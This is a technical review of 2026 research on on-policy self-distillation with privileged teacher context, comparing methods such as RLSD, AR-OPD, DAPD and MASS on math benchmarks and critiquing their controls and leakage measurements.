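In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of comparison for accuracy. Their dataset, AMPLE-MATH, has 5,319 mathematics problems, each with six references that end in the same verified answer but differ in how much reasoning they include.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on 1,536 of the problems. As in Zhao and colleagues' method, the student wrote direct answers of up to 1,024 tokens, and a frozen teacher scored them in thinking mode. The student can still learn from the teacher in the reference-free control, because only the teacher uses thinking mode during training. The table gives accuracy gains at step 100 on 384 test problems, which the student answered in thinking mode.

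| Teacher's reference | Average tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1.80 |
| Answer to another problem | 13 | +1.67 |
| Answer only | 13 | +2.41 |
| Central method | 76 | +2.15 |
| Key steps | 284 | +2.80 |
| Polished solution | 526 | +3.10 |
| Narrative summary | 841 | +2.54 |
| Full reasoning trace | 4,916 | +2.38 |

The control, which used no reference, achieved more than half of even the largest gain. The polished solution added 1.30 points to the control's result (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41), but this isn't statistically significant after correcting for the six references tested. The full trace added about 0.6 points, and its interval includes zero. On the three usual competitions at step 50, the student gained 4.1 points with no reference, 4.9 with the polished solution and 2.3 with the full trace.

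The gains were largest on problems that the untrained model had failed in all four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time when it could think. This suggests that training mainly helped the student use an ability the model already had. The direct and thinking modes share weights, so training on a thinking teacher's scores for direct answers can improve both.

SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, benefited more from the reference. At step 50, the student trained with the full trace scored 2.0 points above the control. By step 100, all the SmolLM3 students scored below the untrained model, but the one trained with the full trace had dropped the least. When the step-50 students had to answer directly, the one trained with the full trace scored 10.6 points below the control instead of 2.0 above it.

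The form of the student's training responses mattered more than the choice of reference. Zhang and colleagues switched the students to long thinking responses and kept the problems, references and teacher the same. Qwen3-1.7B's gains turned into losses with all three references, and SmolLM3's gain with the full trace also became a loss.

This agrees with Kaur and colleagues' results, but it doesn't identify the cause. The long responses differ from the short ones in mode, in length, and in how much of the response the loss covers, since the loss applies only to the first 1,024 tokens. Covering more of each response seemed to gain about four points, but most of that came from comparing step 25 of one run with step 50 of another. At the same step, the advantage was less than one point.

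### What remains of the suppression account

The penalty on doubt words can't alone explain why training on long thinking answers hurts a model while training on short direct ones helps, because Zhang and colleagues found the penalty in both cases. In the untrained Qwen model, every reference lowered the average probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "check" on both kinds of answer.

They also excluded or reduced the loss at the positions where the student had written such a word, using the full trace or the polished solution as reference. The words' frequency changed by between −0.3% and +1.1%. Accuracy was 0.65 to 0.78 points lower than with the full loss, and all four intervals included zero.

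This weakens the account but doesn't refute it. The students in this test trained on direct answers, where OPSD was already helping, so there was no loss of accuracy to repair. The edit also left much of the pressure against doubt words in place, because the loss compares whole distributions. Wherever the student wrote "so" but could have written "wait", a confident teacher still lowers the probability of "wait". A better test would remove the doubt words from the comparison at every position and train on long thinking responses.

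Kim and colleagues' penalty experiment is still evidence that a student can lose accuracy if training suppresses its expressions of doubt strongly enough. But nobody has shown that this is the main reason thinking models get worse under OPSD. Shorter responses and fewer forks could lower accuracy even if those expressions stayed just as common.

### When the wrong solution teaches better

Zhang and colleagues also gave the teacher a reference of matched length from another problem. In two single-seed comparisons, the student scored about two points lower than with the correct reference, roughly the same as the control without a reference.

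Shrestha and Tessier got a very different result in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested it on direct answers. The table shows averages over MATH-500 and the three competitions.

| Teacher | Reference | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 35.6 |
| Direct | Correct solution | 59.5 |
| Direct | Solution to another problem | 67.6 |
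| Thinking | Correct solution | 59.4 |
| Thinking | None | 60.3 |

With a teacher in direct mode, using the wrong solution gave a result eight points higher than using the right one. The wrong solution can't have taught the student how to solve the problem. Perhaps any long piece of mathematics in the prompt makes the teacher favour more careful working, and the wrong solution does this without also supplying an answer that makes the teacher rush. Shrestha and Tessier found that the students' predictions had moved more in the direction of the untrained model's thinking mode than in that of the reference's influence. But comparisons that used a different problem's context reproduced much of both alignments, so these measurements don't identify the mechanism either.

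The gains are large because the test was in direct mode, where the untrained model does badly. It scored 25% on AIME 2024, compared with about 75% in thinking mode. Zhang and colleagues tested in thinking mode, where there is much less ability left to recover.

### Answers, hints and solutions

If the full solution adds so little, a shorter context might do as well. In September 2026, Tian, Liu and colleagues had a large model rewrite each solution as three kinds of hint (*What Should a Self-Teacher See?*). One names a strategy, one describes the structure of the problem without giving a method, and one gives only the type of problem. The hints average 18 to 39 tokens, compared with 657 for the solutions. The teacher was again in thinking mode, and the student wrote direct answers. The table averages the best avg@12 from each of the three competitions.

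| Teacher's context | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Strategy | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Structure | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Type of problem | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The smallest student did best with the full solution. The larger ones did slightly better with a hint, though the best hint depended on the model. Tian and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with three seeds. Naming the type of problem beat the full solution by an average of 0.96 points at 4B and 0.49 at 8B, but made no difference at 1.7B.

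Telling the teacher a problem's type reveals almost nothing about the solution, yet it works as well as giving the teacher a full solution. This fits the view that most of the gain comes from the thinking teacher. But the comparison has no student whose teacher received only the problem, so it doesn't show how much the hints contributed.

A context that changes the teacher's predictions more does not always produce a better student. Giving the teacher the full solution produced the largest initial KL between teacher and student at every model size, but it produced the best student only at 1.7B.

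Detailed context looks more useful on tasks with many steps. In October, *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 contexts on household tasks in a text world, tasks in simulated phone apps, and customer service for a shop. The contexts included full records of a successful attempt, short summaries, and "skills", which add reusable strategies and an analysis of mistakes. Full records generally worked best. Adding the environment's responses to the record helped the students that don't think at length on the first two types of task. The student that does think at length benefited less consistently, and the extra detail reduced its gains on customer service.

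The teacher and student here had the same weights and ran in the same mode. Without privileged context, their predictions would have been identical and the student would have learned nothing, so the untrained model serves as the control without a reference. The gains therefore depended on the teacher having something extra in its context. One reason may be that the record describes how the environment behaves, which a student can't work out by thinking longer.

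A context could also address the student's own mistakes. In Zou and colleagues' study, skills were usually the best kind of hint, which suggests that an analysis of mistakes is more useful than a plain summary. But when the researchers combined the distillation signal with GRPO, checklists written from a successful attempt and one of the student's failures ranked below both skills and full records. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) finds the student's error and excludes the valid text before it from the loss. Its answers varied more than SDPO's on all five tasks by one measure, the share of distinct word pairs. That could be as much because it trains on less of the response as because of the critique. Robert and Qader mention giving the teacher a list of criteria for a good answer instead. Several lines of reasoning can meet the criteria, so more of the student's variety survives.

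### Predicting which context will help

Training a student for every candidate context takes a lot of compute, so Zou and colleagues compared three measurements they could make before training. For three students on three tasks, they calculated how closely each measurement's ranking of the contexts matched the ranking by the students' scores after training.

Measuring how much the context improves the teacher's own success rate worked well on the app tasks (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.96) but failed elsewhere, with correlations as low as −0.56. On the household tasks, the teacher could copy the final action from the record without doing the steps before it. In customer service, it could read an answer from the record without making the required change to the database. Both shortcuts raised the teacher's success rate, but the student couldn't use them.

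Another measurement is how far the context shifts the probabilities of the tokens the student wrote. The correlation was between 0.65 and 0.95 in eight of nine cases, and −0.84 in the ninth, the thinking student on customer service.

The third, *error-step contrast*, asks whether the teacher objects in the right places. A judge model marks the steps where a failed attempt went wrong. For each marked step $j$ of an attempt $\tau$ at task $x$, the calculation is

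$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_j|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_j} \max\!\left(0,\; \ln \frac{p_S(y_t)}{p_T(y_t)}\right) - b(x, j)$$

where $\mathcal{T}_j$ is the set of tokens in the step and $b(x, j)$ is the average of the same quantity at step $j$ over all attempts at the task. The contrast is the mean over all marked steps. If the student gives each token of a wrong action a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the first term is 1.39. With a baseline of 0.30, the step contributes 1.09.

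This was the only measurement with a positive correlation in all nine cases, although the correlations ranged from 0.94 down to 0.10, which is close to useless. The size of the shift was often a better guide, but it was seriously misleading in one case.

### An audit in four stages

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026), an audit from Meta dated 15 October, is the most detailed test of how a solution's benefit gets lost. It divides the path from solution to student into four stages. The teacher must be able to use the solution, this ability must make its token probabilities useful targets, the student must learn from those targets, and what it learned must show when it works alone. The table gives percentages for the first two stages and percentage points for the last row.

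| Measurement | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher solves hard problems, without and with the solution | 2.9, 40.5 | 1.1, 64.2 | 0.0, 58.6 |
| Teacher recovers from a student's error, without and with the solution | 48.5, 74.5 | 66.0, 88.5 | 63.0, 88.5 |
| Success after choosing a continuation by the student's scores, and by the informed teacher's | 57.4, 63.1 | 73.7, 74.3 | 80.5, 79.3 |
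| Student's lead when its teacher had no solution | +1.4 | +15.2 | +8.6 |

The teacher used the solution, since a solution to another problem gave it no such advantage. But it was poor at locating students' errors. When shown one piece of reasoning from just before an error and another from just after it, the teacher with the solution judged both correctly in only 6.5% to 13.0% of cases. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, although some of the teacher's failures were responses that the program couldn't parse. The teacher seems to have recovered by using the solution to solve the problem again, without needing to identify the mistake.

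The teacher's token probabilities were little better as a guide to errors, since in most settings the teacher disagreed with the student about as much on correct responses as on wrong ones. Its scores helped choose a better continuation only for the smallest model. Feng and colleagues had shown with strings of bits that a perfect teacher can have nothing to teach the student, and the same problem appears here in a milder form on real mathematics.

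The last row compares students after 100 steps on five competitions. As in Zhao and colleagues' method, a thinking teacher had trained them on direct answers, but here they were also tested in direct mode. At 4B and 8B, the students did much better when the teacher had the problem without the solution, though at 1.7B the interval includes zero. Qiu and Agarwal call this *reasoning arbitrage*, because the student gains from the same model's thinking mode. When the students could think during the test, the solution made little difference. The students of the informed teacher were ahead by one to two points at step 20, so a short run would have favoured the solution.

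The gain from thinking teachers also had limits. On problems that the model had failed in all 16 direct attempts, students reached only 3% to 7% accuracy in direct mode after about 16 passes through the data. The same students succeeded in 62% to 78% of attempts when they could think.

The solution can still help when teacher and student are both in thinking mode. Standard OPSD lowered the average by 1.9 to 3.6 points, but a variant called Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone, raised it by 0.7 to 1.9 points. This improvement required the solution, because without it the teacher is identical to the untrained student and gives no training signal.

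For the fourth stage, Qiu and Agarwal collected examples in which the teacher corrected an error in the student's reasoning, and fine-tuned the 4B and 8B students on them. The students got better at predicting corrections to other problems, but when they continued from an error themselves, they recovered less often than with standard OPSD. The test had only 20 to 25 problems per model, and it left little room for improvement because the untrained models already solved about nine in ten.

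### Controls for a sound test

*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) concludes from the literature that OPSD's results depend on both what the teacher sees and how its probabilities enter the loss. A test that changes the context along with other parts of the setup can't show that the context caused the result. The control without a reference should therefore keep the same loss, training responses and teacher thinking mode. If removing the reference leaves teacher and student identical, the untrained model is the right comparison.

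Shrestha and Tessier tested a wrong reference solution of similar length to separate the effect of a solution's content from the effect of having any solution in the prompt. The correct solution produced a gain of 23.9 points, and the wrong one produced a larger gain. Without this comparison, they could have attributed the 23.9 points to the content of the correct solution.

Scores from different contexts often differ by about a point, so comparing them takes several seeds. At step 200, Tian and colleagues' smallest student scored 0.83 points lower on average when its teacher had a description of the problem's structure than when the teacher had the full solution. The standard deviation across three seeds was 2.33, so either context could have come out ahead in a single run. Researchers should also fix the checkpoint in advance or choose it using a separate set of problems.

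The test has to allow the model as many tokens as it would have in use. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, Kaur and colleagues' students looked unharmed or improved. A model with two modes has to be tested in both, since the same reference can help in one and hurt in the other.

The student's pass@k needs to be compared with that of both the untrained model and a student distilled without the context, because a comparison with GRPO alone can't show whether the context caused a loss of variety.

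Finally, most of this evidence comes from Qwen3 models. In AMPLE-MATH, a full reasoning trace added 0.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B at step 100 and 2.0 for SmolLM3-3B at step 50. The recipe that lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 5.7 points lowered the score of OLMo-7B-Think, a model of similar size, by only 0.8.

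## April to October 2026: methods that limit what the student copies

Giving the teacher a worked solution can improve its guidance, but it can also teach the student habits that make sense only when the solution is visible. From April 2026, several groups tried to keep the improved guidance while limiting what the student copies. Their methods change how strongly the teacher influences the student, what target the student is trained on, which tokens get the most weight, or what context the teacher is given.

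### Letting the reward set the direction

RLSD, which Yang and colleagues proposed alongside their criticism of OPSD, is GRPO with one addition. It slightly raises or lowers the response's advantage $A$ for each token, using a teacher that knows the final answer $c$:

$$w_t = \left(\frac{p_T(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})}{p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)}, \qquad \hat{A}_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\big]$$

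Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8. In a correct response with an advantage of 1.73, $w_t$ is 1.6, which the clip reduces to 1.2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the token's advantage becomes 1.90. In a wrong response with an advantage of −0.58, the method inverts the ratio, and the same token gets −0.52. The teacher's higher probability therefore increases the token's reward in a correct response and reduces its penalty in a wrong one, but a wrong answer still makes the token less likely.

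Yang and colleagues started $\lambda$ at 0.5 and lowered it to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. The teacher could therefore change an advantage by at most 10%, and it had no influence for the last 150 steps. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and averaged its accuracy over five image-reasoning benchmarks.

| Method | Teacher's context | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 51.49 |
| GRPO | – | 53.86 |
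| OPSD | Full worked solution | 52.49 |
| SDPO | A successful attempt | 52.74 |
| RLSD | Final answer | 56.18 |

GRPO also serves as a control without the reference answer, because a teacher without that answer in its input would be almost identical to the student, and every weight would be close to 1. The lead of 2.32 points over GRPO is therefore an estimate of what the hidden answer added. It is surprisingly large for an adjustment of at most 10% that ends a quarter of the way through training, and the scores have no error ranges. The comparison with OPSD is less controlled, because the two methods also differ in the teacher's context, the learning rate and the use of a reward.

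Yang and colleagues say they have proved that RLSD is immune to leakage, because the hidden answer can't affect the direction of the updates. This is true of each token's gradient separately, since its weight is always positive. But an update to the model adds up the gradients of many tokens, and changing their weights can change the direction of the sum. If two tokens have gradients of equal length at right angles, equal weights give an update at 45 degrees, while weights of 1.1 and 0.9 give one at about 39 degrees. The reward also carries information about the hidden answer, since a program computes the reward by checking responses against that answer.

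The proof also assumes there are tokens that the student would never write. But a language model gives every token some probability, and a student may already write "the reference solution" occasionally. If such a response is correct, GRPO reinforces the phrase, and RLSD reinforces it slightly more when the teacher favours it. RLSD probably leaks little, because the teacher's influence is so small, but Yang and colleagues report how often the unseen solution is mentioned only for OPSD and its variants, not for RLSD.

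### A target between two teachers

AR-OPD keeps the teacher's distribution as the target but moderates it. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, uses two copies of the teacher. One reads the first half of the worked solution with the final answer removed, and the other reads all of it. The target starts from the half-solution teacher and adds a fraction $\lambda$ of the further shift that the full solution causes:

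$$\ln q(v) = \ln p_{\text{half}}(v) + \lambda\,\big[\ln p_{\text{full}}(v) - \ln p_{\text{half}}(v)\big] - C$$

The constant $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the method is ordinary distillation from the full solution. The default, $\lambda = 0.6$, makes the target proportional to $p_{\text{half}}^{0.4}\, p_{\text{full}}^{0.6}$.

Take an invented example in which the student is halfway through a problem whose answer is 42, and only three next tokens are possible.

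| Next token | Half solution | Full solution | Before normalising | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let", which begins the next step | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.330 | 0.46 |
| "So" | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.229 | 0.32 |
| "42" | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.154 | 0.22 |

The full-solution teacher gives more probability to stating the answer immediately than to taking the next step, and the combined target reverses this. But the combined target still gives "42" a probability of 0.22. If the student gives it 0.01, training pushes the student towards an answer it hasn't worked out, though less strongly than training on the full-solution teacher alone would.

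Zhang's case for the half solution rests partly on how well each teacher's scores predict whether a response is correct. If one correct and one wrong response are drawn at random, the half-solution teacher ranks the correct one higher 76.6% of the time and the full-solution teacher 77.9%, so the second half of the solution adds little to this judgement. Zhang also reports that the full-solution teacher's success rate falls from 90.18% on problems with short solutions to 9.09% on those with the longest. On that last group, the half-solution teacher does 9.1 points better. Both the 9.09% rate and the 9.1-point gap are about one in eleven, so the group may contain very few problems.

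He trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, programming, chemistry and medical questions. AR-OPD averaged 70.3 over seven benchmarks, compared with 67.9 for full-solution distillation and 65.2 for half-solution distillation. The mathematics scores somewhat overstate the method's performance. AR-OPD's results of 74.6 on MATH-500 and 57.5 on AMC 2023 match the best scores from a test of different values of $\lambda$, but the MATH-500 score comes from $\lambda = 0.8$ and the AMC score from $\lambda = 0.6$. At the default of 0.6, the MATH-500 score was 71.6, slightly below the 71.8 at $\lambda = 1$.

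Zhang also counted "shortcut events". At each of 21 checkpoints, the student wrote 5,000 responses to new mathematics problems, and a rule-based program flagged those that mentioned a solution the student couldn't see, stated an answer confidently without deriving it, or used a clue that wasn't in the prompt. The claim of 21.7% fewer shortcuts comes from the last checkpoint, where the program flagged 18 responses from AR-OPD and 23 from full-solution distillation. A difference of five responses could easily be chance. The averages over all checkpoints, 7.52 for AR-OPD and 12.95 for full-solution distillation, are better evidence, although they come from one training run per method. AR-OPD's final count is more than twice its average, so its student was also taking more shortcuts late in training.

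### Giving both models the same information

An informed teacher may do better than its student because it is more skilled or because it has read the solution. DOPD tries to tell these apart. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*, distil a larger model into a smaller one and give both of them a hint $c$ during training. For each token the student wrote, the program calculates

$$G_t = \left| \ln \frac{p_T(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})}{p_S(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})} \right|$$

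Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.90. If the student with the same hint gives it 0.85, $G_t$ is 0.06, and the student mainly lacked the hint. If the student with the hint gives the token only 0.30, $G_t$ is 1.10, and the student probably lacks the skill to use the hint. The size of the gap and the two probabilities then determine the target.

| Gap | Probabilities with the hint | Target | Weight |
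|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Teacher's is higher | Teacher with the hint | 1 |
| Large | Student's is higher | Student with the hint | 0.6 |
| Small | Both fairly high | Teacher with the hint | 0.6 |
| Small | Both low | Student with the hint | 0.3 |

In every row, the target comes from a model that is given the hint, while the student is not given it. DOPD therefore uses skill to choose where to train the student, but its targets still reflect both skill and information from the hint.

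With Qwen3-8B as teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as student, DOPD averaged 51.4 over eight benchmarks. The untrained student averaged 39.1, ordinary on-policy distillation 43.9, and the teacher 52.8. To test whether the gap identifies useful tokens, Yu and colleagues left a fifth of the tokens out of ordinary distillation. Leaving out those with the largest gaps roughly halved the gain at step 100, while leaving out random tokens or those with the smallest gaps made little difference. This doesn't show that large gaps reflect skill, because tokens on which two models disagree strongly tend to contribute most to the loss, whatever the cause of the disagreement.

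Much of DOPD's gain depends on the hints, which GPT-5.4 wrote as outlines of the steps, without working them out or giving the answer.

| Context | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 39.4 |
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Outline with the steps worked out | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Outline of the steps | 71.3 | 49.8 |

With no hint, DOPD did slightly worse than ordinary distillation. It did worse still when the hint was the final answer, even though RLSD's student improved with a teacher that had read the final answer. A final answer may be a poor guide to what the student should write next but still help decide which of the student's tokens deserve more credit.

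DAPD applies the idea of equal information to OPSD, where teacher and student are the same model. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, work with two texts for each problem, the student's response and the reference solution. They compute three distributions for the tokens of each text:

- "None" comes from the model with only the problem, as in use.
- "Cross" comes from the model with the other text in its input. For the student's response, this is the usual OPSD teacher.
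- "Self" comes from the model with the same text in its input that it is now predicting.

Cross and Self are both conditioned on a complete response, so neither has more information than the other. DAPD uses the OPSD loss, which trains None towards Cross, and adds two "anchors" that train Self towards None and Self towards Cross. It applies these three losses to both texts, for six in total.

To isolate the cause of the damage from OPSD, Wu and colleagues replaced its loss with the anchor between Self and Cross. Averaged over five model sizes, accuracy fell from 60.56 before training to 59.46 after 300 steps with the anchor, and to 53.24 with OPSD. They conclude that unequal information causes the damage. But the anchor never directly trains the predictions that the student makes without help, so it should change those predictions less, for better or worse. The anchor could therefore have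 done less harm because it trained the student more gently, even if something other than unequal information caused the damage from OPSD.

The full method beat OPSD at every size. The scores are avg@12, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Model | Untrained | OPSD | DAPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.85 | 42.04 | 43.98 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.20 | 62.59 | 65.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.00 | 65.00 | 67.41 |
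| Qwen3-14B | 68.80 | 68.89 | 70.93 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.00 | 70.28 | 73.06 |

OPSD gives almost no benefit at 8B and above, while DAPD stays two to three points above the untrained model. But Wu and colleagues used a single seed, and they chose DAPD's loss weights for each model size by comparing scores on these same competitions. At 4B, one of the other weightings scored 62.59, the same as OPSD. The reported scores also seem to come from favourable checkpoints. The DAPD column averages 64.13, but the average over the five sizes peaked at 63.65 during training and had fallen to 60.90 by step 300, though DAPD does slow this late decline.

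Wu and colleagues replaced the reference solution with a second response from the student, without checking whether either response was right. The score was 65.00 at 4B and 67.41 at 8B, almost the same as with the solution. So DAPD's advantage over OPSD at these sizes comes mainly from how it combines two texts, and very little from privileged content.

Their measure of "privilege illusion" is stricter than Zhang's. A response counts if it states that its derivation has failed, attributes a specific answer to memory or an outside source, and is wrong. In one example, an OPSD student writes that it is stuck and that it recalls the answer is likely 36/7, then submits a result based on that. At steps 250 and 300 combined, 33 of 10,800 OPSD responses met the definition, compared with 18 for the anchor alone and 9 for DAPD. OPSD's students also gave more wrong answers, and only wrong answers can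 count, but the difference is far too small to explain the 73% drop from OPSD to DAPD.

The untrained models did this too, in 4 of 5,400 responses. The test problems weren't in the training data, so no teacher had shown the students the solutions. The students' habit of claiming to know an answer grew during training, and tracking it is probably the closest any of these groups came to measuring dependence on unseen context.

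### Following the teacher less where it disagrees

*DemoPSD* starts from the assumption that where teacher and student disagree strongly, the hidden context is probably the reason. Its target is a weighted product like AR-OPD's, with the student in place of the half-solution teacher:

$$q(v) \propto p_T(v)^{1-\alpha}\, p_S(v)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.3\,\big[\sigma(\beta d) - 0.5\big]$$

Here $d$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models at that position, $\beta$ sets how sharply the method responds to disagreement, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0.5 towards 1. The weight on the student, $\alpha$, is therefore zero when the models agree and never exceeds 0.15. If there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives one a probability of 0.90 while the student gives it 0.01, the target for that token is 0.76 even at the maximum $\alpha$. The target also depends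 on the student's current distribution, so it moves closer to the teacher as the student moves towards it. DemoPSD therefore slows the copying at such positions but sets no point at which it stops.

The paper includes a theorem that the method reduces leakage. It defines leakage as the squared log ratio between teacher and student, multiplied by $(1-\alpha)^2$, and the theorem holds because this factor is below 1. Multiplying the whole distillation loss by 0.9 would satisfy the same theorem. At the average values of $\alpha$ in the experiments, the factor reduces this measure of leakage by 6% to 11%.

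The experiments are more persuasive. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on multiple-choice questions in four sciences, with one of its own correct answers as the teacher's context. Its average accuracy was 65.1% with DemoPSD, 63.4% with SDPO and 60.5% with GRPO. The difference between DemoPSD and SDPO was much larger on GPQA, a set of harder science questions from outside the training data, where DemoPSD averaged 54.4% and SDPO 46.5%. SDPO's accuracy on GPQA's chemistry questions fell from 40.5% to 28.6% during training.

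The paper uses accuracy on these unfamiliar questions as a proxy for reduced leakage. But a student can also lose accuracy on new questions because its responses have become too short or too uniform, and DemoPSD's students kept 33% to 98% more token entropy than SDPO's. The value of $\beta$ also differed for each science. In biology, one setting gave 39.25% and another gave 36.88%, the same as SDPO's score.

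Purified OPSD identifies the unwanted part of the signal more specifically. It estimates what a teacher would predict from the solution without the problem, and subtracts that from the ordinary teacher's signal. A teacher can copy the next line of the solution without the problem, so the subtraction removes most of the signal favoring that line. The signal for a step that requires both the problem and the solution remains, even if the student could not have found that step alone. In Wu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, Purified OPSD averaged 56.25 over six benchmarks, compared with 55.34 for OPSD. About three quarters of that gain came from programming, tool use and instruction following. On the three mathematics competitions, the difference was about half a point.

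### Changing what the teacher reads

These methods all start with a teacher that has the full context and then correct its signal. MASS changes the context itself. A student without the solution can at best match an averaged teacher, so Yang and colleagues had suggested averaging over several valid solutions directly. Since most training problems come with only one, Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow (2026), in *MASS*, make several versions of it by hiding different parts:

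1. Split the solution into short spans at punctuation marks.
2. Make several copies, and hide each span in each copy at random.
3. Have the teacher score the student's response once with each copy.
4. Average the resulting distributions and use the average as the target.

With few copies, the average is noisy, so each token's loss has a weight. Leaving out a small constant, the weight is

$$w_t = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{S_t + \lambda B_t}{S_t + V_t}\right\}$$

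$S_t$ is the squared distance between the student and the averaged teacher, and $V_t$ estimates the error from using only a few copies. If $S_t$ is 0.03, $V_t$ is 0.01 and $B_t$ is zero, the weight is 0.75. $B_t$ is positive where the student and a teacher with the full solution differ from the averaged teacher in the same direction, and it strengthens the correction there. Over time, the method also learns which spans influence the teacher most and adjusts how often it hides them.

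Hiding parts of a solution doesn't change its approach, so an algebraic solution won't become a geometric proof. Liu and colleagues tested whether the averaged teacher still supports other approaches by measuring the probability it gives to a different correct solution. Hiding parts once made little difference, but averaging several partly hidden versions raised that probability substantially. Some of the increase comes from the measure itself, which averages log-probabilities. If one version gives a token a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, averaging the probabilities gives 0.5, while averaging their logs corresponds to a probability of 0.3.

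| Model | Untrained | OPSD | RLSD | MASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 41.2 | 44.9 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 62.7 | 65.3 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.0 | 69.0 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 61.3 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 68.1 |

MASS had the highest average score across the same three competitions for all four models. It requires an extra pass through the teacher for each version of the solution. Liu and colleagues also found that OPSD's students used words such as "wait" and "perhaps" less and less as training went on, while MASS's students used them slightly less at first and then returned to their earlier rate.

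ViCuR restricts the teacher's context to cues that the student could recover from its own input. In principle this removes the obstacle, because a student that learns to find the cue can match its teacher, just as the driver with only a camera could learn to recognise a red light that its teacher read off a map. DOPD's version for images similarly gives the teacher labelled boxes around the relevant objects. Its student scored 67.4 and 67.2 on two benchmarks, compared with 64.6 and 63.2 when the context was the final answer. The restriction suits reasoning and perception but would be useless for storing the pump manual, because the student cannot work out the seal's rated life from the question.

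Agents may need a different way to benefit from hidden context, and in September 2026 Su and colleagues proposed self-practice. On the music task, their self-distilled agent had copied its teacher's two quick steps without learning the knowledge behind them. A teacher that already has the information doesn't need to demonstrate looking it up, but an agent can learn to look things up through practice, where its actions produce feedback.

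### How far the results can be compared

The groups mostly trained different models, so their scores can't be ranked directly. The exceptions are the DAPD and MASS groups, which both trained Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B on mathematics problems from the OpenThoughts collection and tested them on the same competitions with twelve answers per problem. MASS scored higher at every size, by 2.4 points at the two smaller sizes and 5.8 at 8B. But the two groups also got different results from the same baseline, OPSD. At 8B, OPSD gained nothing in Wu and colleagues' tests and three points in Liu and colleagues', and its final scores differed by four points. The 8B result is therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

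Tests by a rival group are more informative, because that group has no reason to tune the method to do well. Liu and colleagues found RLSD 2.2 to 3.7 points better than OPSD on four text models, although Yang and colleagues had developed it on images. DOPD averaged 53.49 across six benchmarks in Wu and colleagues' comparison, about a point below the untrained model. That may not be a fair test, because DOPD relies on a gap in skill between a larger teacher and a smaller student. If the teacher was a copy of the 4B student, there would have been almost no gap.

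| Method | Models trained | Evidence on dependence |
|---|---|---|
| RLSD | Qwen3-VL-8B | None for RLSD itself |
| AR-OPD | Qwen2.5-7B | Responses flagged by fixed rules |
| DAPD | Qwen3, five sizes | Wrong answers credited to memory or a source |
| DOPD | Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL, several sizes | None |
| DemoPSD | Qwen3-4B | Accuracy on unfamiliar questions |
| MASS | Qwen3, three sizes, and OLMo-7B | Response length and words of doubt |

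All six groups report better accuracy than OPSD or a closely related method, and this is fairly well supported. Two of them counted behaviour that suggests dependence, but both counts rely on statements in the student's output about its sources or certainty. Neither count would detect a student that skips a step, without mentioning it, because its teacher had the result. Su and colleagues could detect such errors because their agent's code had to run. In mathematics, someone would have to check whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and none of these groups did that.

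## July 2025 to October 2026: what keyword filters miss

To stop the student from referring to a document it can't see, *GATES* deleted training text that contained words such as "document", "passage" and "text". But a tutor can use a document without mentioning it. Suppose the aim is to teach reasoning, and a tutor with the pump manual writes these sentences while answering four different questions.

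| Tutor's sentence | Source of the content | Filter | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "According to the passage, the main seal lasts 4,000 hours." | Only the manual | Drops it | Drop |
| "The main seal lasts 4,000 hours, so running for 8,000 hours takes two." | Only the manual, for the seal's life | Keeps it | Drop |
| "Divide the running hours by the seal's life to get the number of seals." | The manual, but the student could work it out | Keeps it | Keep |
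| "The alarm sends a text message every six hours, so four a day." | The question | Drops it | Keep |

The filter gets two of the four right. It wrongly removes the one about the text message, which only wastes a good example. Keeping the sentence about the 4,000 hours is a worse mistake, because it trains the student to state a figure it has no access to.

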